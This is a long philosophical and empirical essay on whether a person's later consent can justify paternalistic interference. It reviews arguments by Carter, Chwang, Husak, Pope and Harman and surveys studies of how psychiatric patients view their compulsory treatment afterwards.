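Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noted that Dworkin had not followed up his own lead. Carter starts from the fact that a paternalistic act seems to violate a person's right to non-interference, and looks for a condition, founded on actual consent, that is both necessary and sufficient to justify such acts. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a critical reply, reproduces the core of it. An interference meets the condition if at least one of these is true:

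1. Before the interference, the subject explicitly consents to it.
2. After the interference, the subject either (i) explicitly consents to it, or (ii) is disposed to consent to it, on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

Carter also excludes some later consent, such as consent that comes from brainwashing.

Under this condition, someone who shouts "no" throughout an intervention has no complaint if she explicitly approves of it a week later. Part (ii) of the second clause goes further, because it covers people who never approve of the intervention. Suppose Mill's officer drags the man off the bridge and then runs to another emergency, leaving the man to think that a lunatic attacked him. If the man would consent on learning about the planks, the officer meets the condition even if nobody ever tells the man about them.

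This is very close to hypothetical consent, although Carter wanted to build on actual consent. The main difference is that the disposition must belong to the man as he is *after* the seizure, whereas hypothetical consent usually concerns what he would have agreed to at the time. This difference hardly matters in the bridge case, but it matters a lot if the interference has changed him.

By 2009, most philosophers had given up on the idea that subsequent consent can make an act permissible. Chwang tried to revive it, partly because it could justify practices such as research on emergency patients who can't be asked beforehand, without appealing to paternalism or hypothetical consent. He argues that each objection to subsequent consent applies equally to prior consent. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, these objections can't show that subsequent consent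 never does.

### Consent and gratitude

Several critics saw later consent as a kind of gratitude. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff titled her article *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?* Chwang discusses an example of Van De Veer's in which a gang of thugs knocks you out, and you miss a flight on which everyone dies. You may be very thankful you missed it, but the thugs still wronged you.

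In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak imagines that his wife runs off with another man, and that the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation. He later marries someone he loves even more and decides that his first wife did him a favour. She still couldn't claim that he had consented to her leaving.

Chwang agrees, but thinks such cases count only against treating consent as gratitude. You can consent to something you don't want, such as eating at a friend's favourite restaurant when you would prefer your own. You can also be glad of something without consenting to it, like the man on the bank who still wants the officer to pay for his torn coat. Chwang thinks Dworkin and Carter encouraged the confusion by writing of "welcoming" and "approval".

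On Chwang's account, a person who consents *doesn't mind* what the helper did, and so gives up any claim against him, though she may still wish he had left her alone. If she has never thought about it, she hasn't consented. Chwang holds that prior consent involves the same attitude, held earlier. In his example, a graduate student cited a draft of his paper in a dissertation and asked for permission afterwards. Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and said so.

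That seems a fair description of what happened with the draft, but people give up claims for many reasons, some of which have little to do with consent. Someone may decide not to sue because lawyers are expensive, or because the culprit is her brother. Chwang tentatively suggests that subsequent consent might simply be forgiveness. This would be a large concession, because we forgive people for wronging us, and if we had consented beforehand there would be nothing to forgive. To have the same effect as prior consent, later consent would have to mean "you did nothing wrong" rather than just "I won't press charges".

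### Reaching back in time

Van De Veer's main objection is that a person who can give up a right still has it until he does. If the officer seizes the man at noon and the man consents only at one o'clock, the man still had his right at noon. In a passage that Chwang quotes, Van De Veer finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how consent at one o'clock could have removed the right an hour earlier, and wonders whether this would require backward causation.

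Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about no longer minding something after it has happened. To explain how this could matter to the earlier act, he compares it to a bank loan. Your power to borrow money today depends on your paying it back in the future.

The comparison is a bit weak, because banks lend when they predict repayment, and you get the money whether or not you repay it. But Chwang is right that a later event can change what is true of an earlier one without causing it. If a man shoots someone on Monday and the victim dies of the wound on Friday, the death makes the shot fatal without causing anything to happen on Monday.

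It seems more useful to ask what consent is for, as Witmer-Rich (2011) does in *It's Good to be Autonomous*. According to Mill, we should respect people's choices because they are the best judges of their own interests. If consent matters for that reason, subsequent consent makes good sense, since people usually judge a film better after seeing it than before. But if consent is meant to let people control what happens to them, subsequent consent comes too late, because the intervention has already happened. So subsequent consent is a coherent idea, but it works much better as evidence of what serves a person than as permission.

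### Death and changes of mind

A helper who is counting on later consent may never get it. Van De Veer points out that lightning or, more likely, a car could hit the person first. In a similar example from Husak, a father won't let four-year-old Billy have his ice cream until he has eaten his vegetables, and a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have an opinion about this. Surely the father did nothing wrong. The same is true if Billy grows up too stubborn or too stupid to see why he should have eaten his vegetables.

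Chwang answers that bad luck can spoil prior consent too, as it did when meddlers tricked the surgeon. Prior and subsequent consent are both open to bad luck if we judge helpers by the facts, but neither is if we judge them by what they could reasonably expect.

This is a good reply to the complaint about luck, but it doesn't give a satisfying account of Billy's father. If we go by the facts, he wronged Billy, though blamelessly, because the consent never came. That is a natural conclusion about the tricked surgeon, who cut into someone who had refused, but a very odd one about a father who insisted that his son eat vegetables. If we go by expectations, the father acted rightly, but Billy's consent can't be what justified him, since it never existed. Carter's condition helps a little with adults, because a man struck by lightning a minute after the seizure may have spent that minute disposed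 to consent, but it doesn't help with four-year-olds, who have no such disposition about vegetables.

Kasachkoff raises the problem of people who keep changing their minds. Someone might resent an intervention at 20, appreciate it at 30 and resent it again at 40. Chwang points out that people also waver beforehand. We can't always go by the last answer before the act, because a patient may have said "no" yesterday while sober and "yes" just now while drunk. There might be no last answer, if she changed her answer after half a second, then after another quarter, then another eighth, and so on without end. And if we could go by the last answer before the act, a defender of later consent could equally go by the first answer after it.

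Feinberg proposed relying on the person's most voluntary answer, and perhaps on the earlier one if two are equally voluntary. Chwang is unsure about this too. He imagines a creature who is muddled all his life apart from five lucid minutes, during which he decides that his favourite red hat is demeaning and orders you never to let him wear it again. It isn't obvious that you should take the hat away.

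Changes of mind are a puzzle for both prior and subsequent consent, but they seem worse for subsequent consent. A patient has given all her prior answers by the time surgery begins, but she can keep changing her later answer until she dies. If her later answers determined whether the operation was permissible, the question could stay open for 50 years. Relying on her first answer after the operation would settle it sooner, but she might give that answer while groggy, relieved or in shock.

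The philosopher Peter Gardner also doubts that later answers are reliable. He observes that people remember the past as better than it was, and that some adults dismiss the sufferings of children, including their own childhood sufferings. Chwang replies that people are too optimistic about the future as well, and he sees no reason to think that they predict more accurately than they remember. This is plausible, but it is a question for psychologists, and the answer may well differ between a week in hospital and a whole upbringing.

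### When the person refused

The objection about sexual assault is the most serious. Chwang imagines a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse, because he has good reason to believe that they always approve afterwards. Chwang grants that this is rape but argues that it doesn't discredit subsequent consent. It is also rape to go ahead if a woman consented yesterday but refuses now, and nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. The better explanation is that when something so intimate is at stake, a refusal at the time outweighs consent from any other time. If you agree to sell your Beatles albums tomorrow for $50, perhaps you should be able to back out too, but your change of heart doesn't need the same protection.

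Chwang also makes a much worse reply. He suggests that the case misleads us because we imagine women who are glad afterwards. If they merely didn't mind afterwards, he writes, "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". This seems to be a reason to reject the account of consent that leads to it.

Sun shows that the problem extends beyond sex. In Sun's example, a man with a broken nose agrees to an operation to restore its function. The surgeon asks whether he would like some cosmetic work at the same time, and the man clearly says no. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether people will like their new noses, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up and loves the result. He says that he would have agreed if he had known how it would look, and he doesn't intend to press charges. Sun thinks that the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

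In another version, the patient is upset when he wakes up, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. According to Sun, Chwang's view implies that the surgeon didn't act wrongly, which is very hard to believe. People stop minding many things because they are busy or tired of being angry.

Chwang could reply that surgery is intimate too, so a refusal at the time should be decisive here as well. Prior consent would do no better, since the surgeon would also wrong a patient who agreed to the cosmetic work last month and refused it this morning. That is correct, but it makes the comparison much less useful to him, because it shows only that subsequent consent is as good as prior consent when the person now refuses. Prior consent is weakest in that case, which is why people who want to bind themselves need such careful directives.

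Subsequent consent is more likely to justify an intervention when nobody refused it, as with an unconscious patient or the man on the bridge. Even then, it doesn't seem to be enough if the helper could have asked. Suppose the surgeon had never mentioned cosmetic work and had just done it. The patient might not mind afterwards, but he could still reasonably say that it was his nose and the surgeon should have asked him. That leaves mainly emergencies, where hypothetical consent can already justify the helper before he acts.

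### Whether the right still protects anyone

Kasachkoff's best-known example, reported in Gunderson's *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008), is that someone who steals your property has committed theft even if you later approve, and you can't turn the theft into borrowing. If you tell the thief to keep what he took, he may keep it from then on, but he still took it without permission.

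A court in the American state of Georgia seems to have thought otherwise in 1908. Witmer-Rich describes the case, in which a man had ridden another man's mule without permission. The owner gave him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he paid. The state prosecuted him anyway, but the court threw out the conviction because the owner had given "ex post facto consent". Yet the owner clearly objected to the ride, since he proposed a whipping for it, so it would be more natural to say that he accepted payment for a wrong than that no wrong had occurred. The court confined its ruling to private wrongs about property, and Witmer-Rich argues that the offence really belonged to civil law.

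Otherwise, American and British criminal law disregards later consent. A Vermont court held in 1860 that such consent had never excused rape. The idea that it could goes back at least to an English statute of 1285, which made it a crime to ravish a woman who "neither assented before nor after". The law's position doesn't settle the moral question, because the state punishes crimes partly on behalf of the whole community and might ignore a victim's later approval even if that approval resolved the matter between the two people. But the law's position fits the view that consent exists to give people control.

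Gunderson explains that a patient controls her right not to be treated without consent by agreeing or refusing. The right makes it wrong to treat her *now*, even if somebody thinks the benefits would be worth it. If she could cancel the right by approving later, it would protect her only weakly and she would have less control, because everyone would have to wait and see whether she approved. By refusing surgery, she would only be telling the surgeon that he had to be right about whether she would approve later.

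Chwang, by contrast, thinks that accepting subsequent consent gives a conscientious helper more to consider, because she must ask whether the person will mind afterwards as well as whether he minds beforehand. This would be true if later consent were an extra requirement, as it was in Gerald Dworkin's remark about parents, where the requirement gives a child some protection. But Carter lets either earlier or later consent justify an interference, so a helper with no earlier consent can go ahead if she expects to get it afterwards. This leaves an adult who has said no with less protection.

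### The helper's forecast

Husak complains that subsequent consent is useless as advice, since a helper can only forecast it. Billy's father wants to know what to do at dinner, and it doesn't help to tell him that he will find out in 20 years whether he was justified.

The father could reply that he has a pretty good idea what Billy will think. Chwang allows for this. He writes that if we judge people by their reasonable expectations, then strictly speaking "consent conveys no power at all", and the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent. He says the same is true of prior consent. But prior consent has already happened, so a surgeon who is unsure about it can check the form or ask his colleagues. Nobody can check future consent, and the helper often has a good deal of influence over whether it is given.

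Forecasts are also easy to overrate. Sun's example stipulates that the surgeon is an excellent judge of how patients will feel. In practice, even relatives, who presumably know the patient much better than a surgeon does, predict treatment choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Forecasts are safer in some cases, such as the man on the bridge, but a helper who is about to override a refusal already has evidence that the other person sees things differently.

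Sun, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's work on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, argues that even an accurate forecast that the person will be glad doesn't justify the act. People can reasonably prefer an outcome that came about only because someone seriously wronged them. The patient who loves his nose can consistently think that the surgeon should have left it alone.

Unlike a forecast of consent, actual later consent can end a quarrel or release the helper from paying compensation. The helper can also learn from the person's response whether he understood her, and he probably learns most when she withholds consent. A mother whose grown children still resent half of what she forbade was often wrong to expect their later approval, and could treat the youngest differently. Psychiatrists can similarly test their forecasts by asking patients about compulsory treatment once it is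 over.

### Doing without consent

Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that scholars and policymakers should abandon all attempts to defend hard paternalism by appeal to consent. In his view, most such defences are either incoherent or lack moral force. A few avoid this problem, but only because they ultimately appeal to beneficence, the good that the interference does.

Subsequent consent fits this diagnosis rather well. If consent means giving permission, it makes little sense to give it for something that is already over. If it means approving or not minding, people can do that later, but doing so doesn't seem to make the earlier act permissible. If a helper relies on his prediction that someone will approve, we can ask why he expects her to. Often he will answer that the treatment will do her good, and then the benefit seems to be his real reason.

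Pope would prefer policymakers to weigh benefits openly against liberty. His earlier dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), sets out when he thinks the benefits justify interference. There must be strong evidence that the interference prevents significant harm, is likely to work, does less harm than it prevents, and restricts the person no more than necessary. There must be no available alternative that is both morally preferable and less restrictive. The person's autonomy interest in what she wants to do must also be either low or irrational.

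Husak also doubts that consent plays any part in justifying the interference. In his view, the father may withhold the ice cream because doing so is reasonable. The interference is small, health is valuable, the method will probably succeed, Billy is badly placed to decide, and a father is the right person to step in. Billy's loud objections do not affect this justification.

Husak extends the argument to prior consent with the example of casinos that let gamblers ban themselves. Smith signed up for a lifetime ban, and years later asks the manager to let him make a modest bet. Jones has the same gambling problem but never signed anything. Husak thinks the manager should treat the two men alike, provided he knows as much about one as about the other. Similarly, a host who keeps a drunken guest's car keys because he asked her to should also keep the keys of one who didn't ask. And Odysseus's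 crew could have ignored his pleas even if he had never given them orders.

The examples of the keys and the Sirens support Husak's conclusion because the danger in them is so great. Taking the keys also isn't purely for the guest's own good, since a drunk driver may kill other people. The casino is a better test, and there his conclusion seems wrong. If the manager turns Jones away for his own good, Jones can ask what business it is of his, whereas with Smith the manager can at least point to Smith's signature. Husak finds his own conclusion somewhat counterintuitive. He suggests that an earlier request matters as evidence of a problem, or because it shifts the burden of proof or entitles others to try especially hard to persuade the person. He also admits that Smith's request may have created a special relationship that entitles this manager to interfere.

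That last possibility gives prior consent a role much like permission. Witmer-Rich adds that a restraint isn't paternalistic if it is justified because it carries out someone's own binding decision. Neither point supports subsequent consent, because a relationship that begins after the interference can't have entitled anyone to interfere, and the helper had no decision to carry out when he acted.

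Pope and Husak are surely right that a helper who acts because he expects to do good should say so. But their conditions don't settle whose values he should use to judge what is good. Pope allows the helper to override an interest that matters greatly to the person if it is irrational. Husak writes that nobody contests the importance of health, though Enoch's Christian Scientist puts her religion above it. A helper could meet either set of conditions while judging entirely by his own standards. If he wants to help people on their own terms, he has to find out what they care about, and what they tell him afterwards is some of the best evidence he will get.

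## What psychiatric patients say before and after compulsory treatment

Psychiatrists are among the few helpers who regularly override adults' refusals and can later ask them about it. Laws on civil commitment (the American term for compulsory admission to a psychiatric hospital) often require that a person have a mental disorder and be either dangerous or unable to look after herself. In 1975 Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, proposed a different basis for commitment. Peele (1976), in *Mental Health and Law*, a review that shares its title with Stone's book, explains Stone's "Thank You Theory". Under this theory, the test is whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the people who locked her up and treated her against her will.

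Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict who is dangerous. He also thought that if courts committed only people proved dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt, hospitals would release the patients they could treat and keep the ones they couldn't. He preferred to justify commitment by its benefit to the patient and leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law.

Stone's test relies on hypothetical consent, although his theory sounds like subsequent consent. A doctor can apply the test before any patient has thanked him. According to Robitscher, who also reviewed the book, the doctor must judge whether a "reasonable man" with the patient's illness and suffering would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment that has produced certain results in similar cases. The doctor may be tempted to imagine a reasonable man who agrees with doctors. Stone also requires that the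 patient have a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, that her refusal be incompetent (which makes Stone a soft paternalist), and that she have a reasonable prospect of treatment in a decent institution. We can only learn from former patients whether they give the thanks that the theory predicts.

### Needing hospital and being grateful for it

For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 267 of them again about a month after discharge. Of the 64 reinterviewed patients who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it (5%) later said they hadn't.

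This is weaker support for Stone than it looks, because some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily, even though they saw no need for it. Of the committed patients who had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it at the second interview. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (20 of 45 did, compared with 13 of 18 among the others).

The patients didn't seem grateful. Their ratings of how much others coerced them, how fairly people treated them and how they felt about the admission hardly changed between the two interviews. If a month at home had simply put them in a better mood, these ratings would probably have improved too. Some patients apparently concluded that they had needed hospital but still resented how they got there.

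*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a more recent South African study, found a similar gap at two hospitals. At discharge, two-thirds of the patients recognised that they had needed to be there, but only just over a third were pleased about it. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites research by Eriksson and Westrin in which 51% of committed patients said someone had violated them as a person during their care.

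A patient can believe that she needed treatment without consenting to it in Chwang's sense, because she may still mind what the staff did. Gardner and colleagues adopt the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's more modest view of later approval. On this view, if enough patients come to approve of their treatment, doctors may have been reasonable not to give the earlier refusals too much weight, though the approval doesn't cancel those refusals.

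### Patients who could decide again

Stone's theory is about patients who have recovered their rationality, and Gardner and colleagues didn't test for that. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London did, in a study of 115 newly admitted patients who lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment. They saw 94 of them again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of them (83%) said that the right decisions had been taken on their behalf. Doctors had used compulsory powers on 21 of the 35, and those 21 approved about as often as the other 14. Of the 49 patients who still lacked capacity but could answer the question, 20 (41%) approved.

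The 83% figure is about the best evidence Stone could hope for, although it comes from only 35 people. But a doctor deciding whether to detain a patient doesn't yet know whether the patient will recover. Only 29 of the 94 patients (31%) had both regained capacity and approved by the second interview, though more may have done so later.

The argument also risks being circular, because if a psychiatrist counts a patient as recovered only once she agrees that she was ill, recovered patients will approve of their treatment almost by definition. The Maudsley researchers reduced this risk by assessing capacity before they asked for the patient's opinion, and by judging how she reached a decision rather than what she decided. They probably didn't remove it, because they assessed whether she could appreciate information about her own illness, which is hard for someone who still thinks she wasn't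 ill.

### From one hospital to another

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries. Three months after compulsory admission, researchers asked patients whether they now found it right or wrong that they had been admitted, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 1,353 who answered, 62.6% gave a score above 5, which the researchers counted as approval.

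Approval after three months varied widely, from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, in an overlapping analysis of the same project. Differences in the patients' diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances didn't account for this variation, which may have come from the law, the staff, or how readily people in each country give favourable answers. Stone was right to ask about "that particular institution", because high approval at a better hospital doesn't justify compulsory treatment at a worse one.

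Approval also depends on when researchers ask. In England, about half of the involuntary patients interviewed approved of their admission after three months. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that after a year, only 40% of the involuntary patients interviewed thought their admission had been justified.

| Where | Who answered | When | What researchers asked | Share approving |
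|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US states | 64 patients who had denied needing hospital | About a month after discharge | Had they needed it? | 52% (39% of the committed patients) |
| Maudsley Hospital, London | 35 patients who had regained capacity | At discharge or after a month | Did others take the right decisions for them? | 83% |
| Ten European countries | 1,353 involuntary patients | Three months after admission | Was it right or wrong to admit them? | 63% |
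| 22 hospitals in England | 396 involuntary patients | A year after admission | Was it right or wrong to admit them? | 40% |
| KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa | Involuntary patients at two hospitals | At discharge | Had they needed it? Were they pleased? | About 67% and just over 33% |

### How far to trust the answers

Many patients never give a second answer. The 1,353 people in the ten-country study were two-thirds of those the researchers had set out to follow. If everyone they lost disapproved, the true approval rate was about 42%, and if everyone they lost approved, it was about 75%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true rate remains uncertain. About half of the eligible patients in the project had never given even a first interview. Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier American study, by Beck and Golowka, in which patients who did well were inadvertently more likely to get a second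 interview.

Patients may also tell researchers what they think the hospital wants to hear. A patient still on the ward could reasonably suspect that calling her detention a mistake would prolong it. About 11% of the people in the ten-country study were still in hospital when they answered, as were some of the Maudsley patients. This problem is less likely in the American interviews, because the patients had gone home, were under no legal compulsion, and spoke to researchers who promised confidentiality.

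A single yes or no doesn't show how strongly patients approve or whether their feelings are mixed. In the European project, someone who chose 6 out of 10 counted as approving, just like someone who chose 10. In the interviews collected in *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, some patients felt protected, others violated, and others both. One compared the experience to having "a mother who takes over" when you have nothing left. Many patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later accepted that hospital had been necessary, particularly to improve their nutrition, although most of them described it in negative terms.

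Recovery also complicates the figures. A patient who gets better may approve of her detention because things turned out well, while another, detained for equally good reasons, may disapprove because the drugs didn't help her. A good decision can turn out badly, so the result is a poor guide to whether the decision was a good one. But if approval depends on recovery, hospitals shouldn't expect patients to approve of treatment that didn't work.

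Disapproval that never changes is harder to interpret, because some of these patients may still be too ill to judge and others may be right. Gardner and colleagues allow that some of their patients didn't need hospital and were there because a clinician had made a mistake, but they had no way to tell these patients from the ones who were too ill to judge. Doctors who explain every complaint as a symptom dismiss the evidence most likely to reveal their own mistakes.

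### What 60% approval means for the next patient

Suppose a psychiatrist knows that 60% of involuntary patients at her hospital approve after three months. She is about to admit a man who says that he isn't ill and wants to go home. His chance of approving is probably lower than 60%.

Some of the patients who approve later never really objected. In Norway, *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said shortly after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients at the psychiatrist's hospital also want to be there, and all 30 still approve after three months. The other 30 approvals then come from the 70 patients who didn't want to be there, an approval rate of about 43%. This is only an illustration, but it is close to the American figure, where 39% of committed patients who had denied needing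 hospital later changed their minds.

A doctor most needs later approval from the patients who object most firmly at the time, but these patients seem to be the least likely to give it. Of 23 American patients who denied both that they needed hospital and that they were mentally ill, only 8 later thought that they had needed it. Patients medicated by force are probably a little less likely to approve as well. In a ten-country study, 57.7% of them approved, compared with 64.6% of the other patients.

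Even if the man really had a 60% chance of approving, the six in ten patients who approve can't consent for the four who don't. The psychiatrist can use the percentage to estimate how often she will be wrong, but she still has to decide whether she may take that risk with him. It seems reasonable for this to depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If he is likely to kill himself tonight, holding him for three days may be justified even if he will probably resent it. A 60% chance of approval seems rather low for six months of medication with serious side effects.

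She would also need to know what happens to people she sends home. These studies cover only admitted patients, so they don't show whether people who refused and went home are glad that the doctors listened. Even if 60% of patients approve of their admission, 70% of similar people might have approved of being left alone. People often come to terms with whatever happened to them, and studying only one group can't show how much of its approval comes from that.

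### Asking before the next episode

The psychiatrist is in a much better position if she has treated this man before. Once he has recovered, she can ask what he thought of his last admission and what he would like her to do next time. If he asks her to treat him even if he refuses, his subsequent approval of the last treatment becomes prior consent to the next, in the form of a self-binding directive.

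Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. 77% said that a "self-binding statement" was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. Such directives suit bipolar disorder unusually well, because severe episodes tend to recur and people usually recover their judgment in between.

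Of these respondents, 565 gave reasons that the researchers could clearly interpret. Among the 463 supporters, 89% wrote that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as quicker treatment (13%) or other benefits such as greater control over their lives (8%). One person who had already given staff permission to detain them under such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

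Most of these people knew something about what they were endorsing, since 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been compulsorily detained. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% against 25%). *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, also found that interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health services. That makes sense, as few people would sign such a document for a hospital that had treated them badly.

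The 65 opponents gave more varied reasons. About half had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the document. Forty per cent thought their judgment during an episode could still be valid, and the same number objected that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", one wrote, with the right to make bad decisions. Others feared that an old document would stop doctors from doing what was best at the time.

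There are two reasons not to read the 77% as the share of patients who want doctors to force treatment on them. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to more than 20,000 people, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. Also, respondents were asked whether the contents of a care plan should prevail over what the person says during an episode. The question didn't mention force, and a plan can refuse treatment as well as request it. One opponent was evidently thinking of refusals, and worried about a plan that kept a dangerously ill person at home.

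Gergel and colleagues note that some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for self-binding directives. The Netherlands has done so since 2008, and under its current act, in force since 2020, a court decides whether to authorise the treatment that the person asked for. The main legal difficulty is that people write these directives to get help before an episode does its damage, when they may still be capable of refusing. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once their capacity was impaired, and that this change would be fairly obvious. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish both compulsory treatment and assessments of mental capacity, yet it also supports everyone's right to plan ahead. It is hard to see how it could accommodate someone whose plan is to ask for compulsory treatment.

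To learn how well directives work, it would be more useful to ask people after an episode whether the staff followed their directive and whether they would sign it again. Opinions about directives can't show this, and neither can a simple count of admissions. Some evidence suggests that joint crisis planning reduces compulsory treatment, but a person who signed a self-binding directive may regard an early compulsory admission as a success. In the survey, 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so.

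One opponent enjoys being manic, gets a lot done, and makes important changes that would be impossible in hospital, but becomes destructive when severely depressed. A directive that covered only depression might suit this respondent very well, which suggests that a good directive would have to allow such limits. But the respondent expected any psychiatrist to press for treatment of the mania too, and didn't expect to win the argument.

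## Approval that the intervention itself produces

Psychiatrists treat patients partly to change how they think. If the treatment works, a patient who later approves of it is judging with a mind the treatment has altered. This is no problem if a drug has lifted a delusion, but a drug that merely made patients docile might win even more approval. The same problem arises with any intervention that changes what a person values, because her later approval may be one of its effects.

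A person's approval is *manufactured* if it exists because the intervention changed her values or judgment in a way that discredits the approval. Not every such change discredits it. Parents and teachers shape children's values and judgment all the time, and hardly anyone thinks this makes a grown child's thanks worthless.

### Brainwashing and upbringing

Carter refused to count later consent that comes from brainwashing. Without an exclusion like this, people could do anything they liked to someone, as long as they also made the victim approve. Chwang tries to explain the basis for the exclusion. He imagines a mad scientist who interferes with bystanders and then brainwashes them into consenting. We could treat the victims as people who have changed their minds. We need a rule for such people anyway, and Chwang thinks any adequate rule will give more weight to what the victims thought before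 the brainwashing.

A consent test can't favour a person's opinion from before an intervention just because it came first. Suppose a cult brainwashes a woman at 20, and her family get her out at 30. At the time, she thinks they are agents of the devil, but once she has recovered, she is glad they came. Her later opinion of the rescue clearly deserves more weight than her earlier one. So we have to know what is wrong with brainwashing before we can say which opinion counts.

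Chwang notices a different gap, since children who grow up in a cult never had the chance to disagree and so don't change their minds. He credits Haley Richmond with the point that ordinary upbringing works in much the same way. Parents restrict their children and also instil the values by which the children later judge the restrictions. Billy may approve of having had to eat his vegetables because the father who insisted on them also taught him to care about his health.

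For these cases, Chwang looks at what causes the consent. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it produces consent by bypassing the person's reasoning. When Mill's officer drags the man off the bridge, he doesn't change how the man thinks, so whether the man consents afterwards still depends on his own judgement of the planks. Chwang adds that prior consent can go wrong in the same way, since brainwashing a patient into agreeing to an operation doesn't make it permissible.

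This seems right about the officer, but Chwang admits that he hasn't worked out which causal routes are legitimate. Upbringing shows how difficult that is. A four-year-old learns to share his toys or say grace mostly by copying people and because he likes being praised, not by reasoning from values he already has. Loving parents and cult parents both rely on this. If genuine approval has to come about through reasoning, neither kind of upbringing seems to produce it. But if it is enough that the grown child can now give reasons for his values, the approval of many people raised in cults will count as genuine, because they can argue for their faith very well.

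Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a similar case from John Rawls about an adult. A psychiatrist is considering shock therapy that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Rawls thought it irrelevant that she might later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Howard explains why Rawls's view is tempting. The psychiatrist says he may treat her because she will be glad, and that she will be glad because he will have treated her. He has told us what will cause her approval, but not what would justify it.

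Howard nonetheless thinks Rawls moves too quickly, since all our values have causes, and the patient may come to have reasons for hers that she can defend without mentioning the treatment. That is a fair point about her new values, but it does little to justify what the psychiatrist did. The patient could have excellent reasons for her new belief and still be wrong to think that he was entitled to give it to her by electric shock.

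### Good reasons to be glad

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that approval can be perfectly reasonable and still give no reason to act. So a helper cannot decide whether to ignore manufactured approval just by checking whether it is irrational or misinformed.

Harman first considers an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She knows that if she works she will be glad tomorrow, and this seems an excellent reason to think that she should. The same reasoning is plainly bad if she is considering a drug that would ruin her life while keeping her delighted with it, because her gladness would then be unreasonable. But even reasonable, informed gladness doesn't always show that a choice is right. If a 14-year-old girl has a baby, she will love the child and be glad, reasonably and with full information, that he exists, yet she should surely wait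 until she is older.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. A similar principle is quite plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same, so a person can treat her better-informed future self as an expert. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom we love. The young mother can think that it would have been better to wait and still reasonably prefer the life that has her son in it. Before she conceives, she has no son to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

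The girl will be glad whatever she does, since if she waits she will love a later child just as much. Harman accepts this, but denies that it makes both choices reasonable. Comparing how glad each choice would make her doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who is only just managing with four children. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child and find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she sensibly stops at four, she will be only mildly pleased with her decision, because people don't feel as strongly about prudence as they do about their children. A helper who assumed that the best intervention is the one people are most grateful for would be wrong for the same reason.

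Later gladness is still often a good sign that a choice was right. If Harman works on her paper, she will be glad she did because working was better, which is also why it was the right choice. Gladness is a less reliable sign when it comes from something else, such as love for a person whom the choice brought into existence, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. In one of Harman's examples, someone who likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves, knowing that the training will make him more respectful of authority and pleased about the change. He can't conclude from his future approval that he should enlist.

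Howard applies the reasoning to decisions we make for others and adds a much crueler case. The journalist A. J. Liebling reported that an old clown from the Fratellini family had explained on French television why good young clowns were so rare. He said that when he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of this.

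Howard doubts the clown's gratitude because it may be what Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference, not because most of us would rather have sound legs. People form adaptive preferences unconsciously to fit the few options they have left, and the father meant to narrow his son's options so that the boy would become a clown. So even a father who thinks clowning is the best profession in the world can't tell whether his son's gladness will be real endorsement or a way of coping. He should also consider that if he left the legs alone, his son would presumably be glad of that too, and there would be no similar reason to doubt it.

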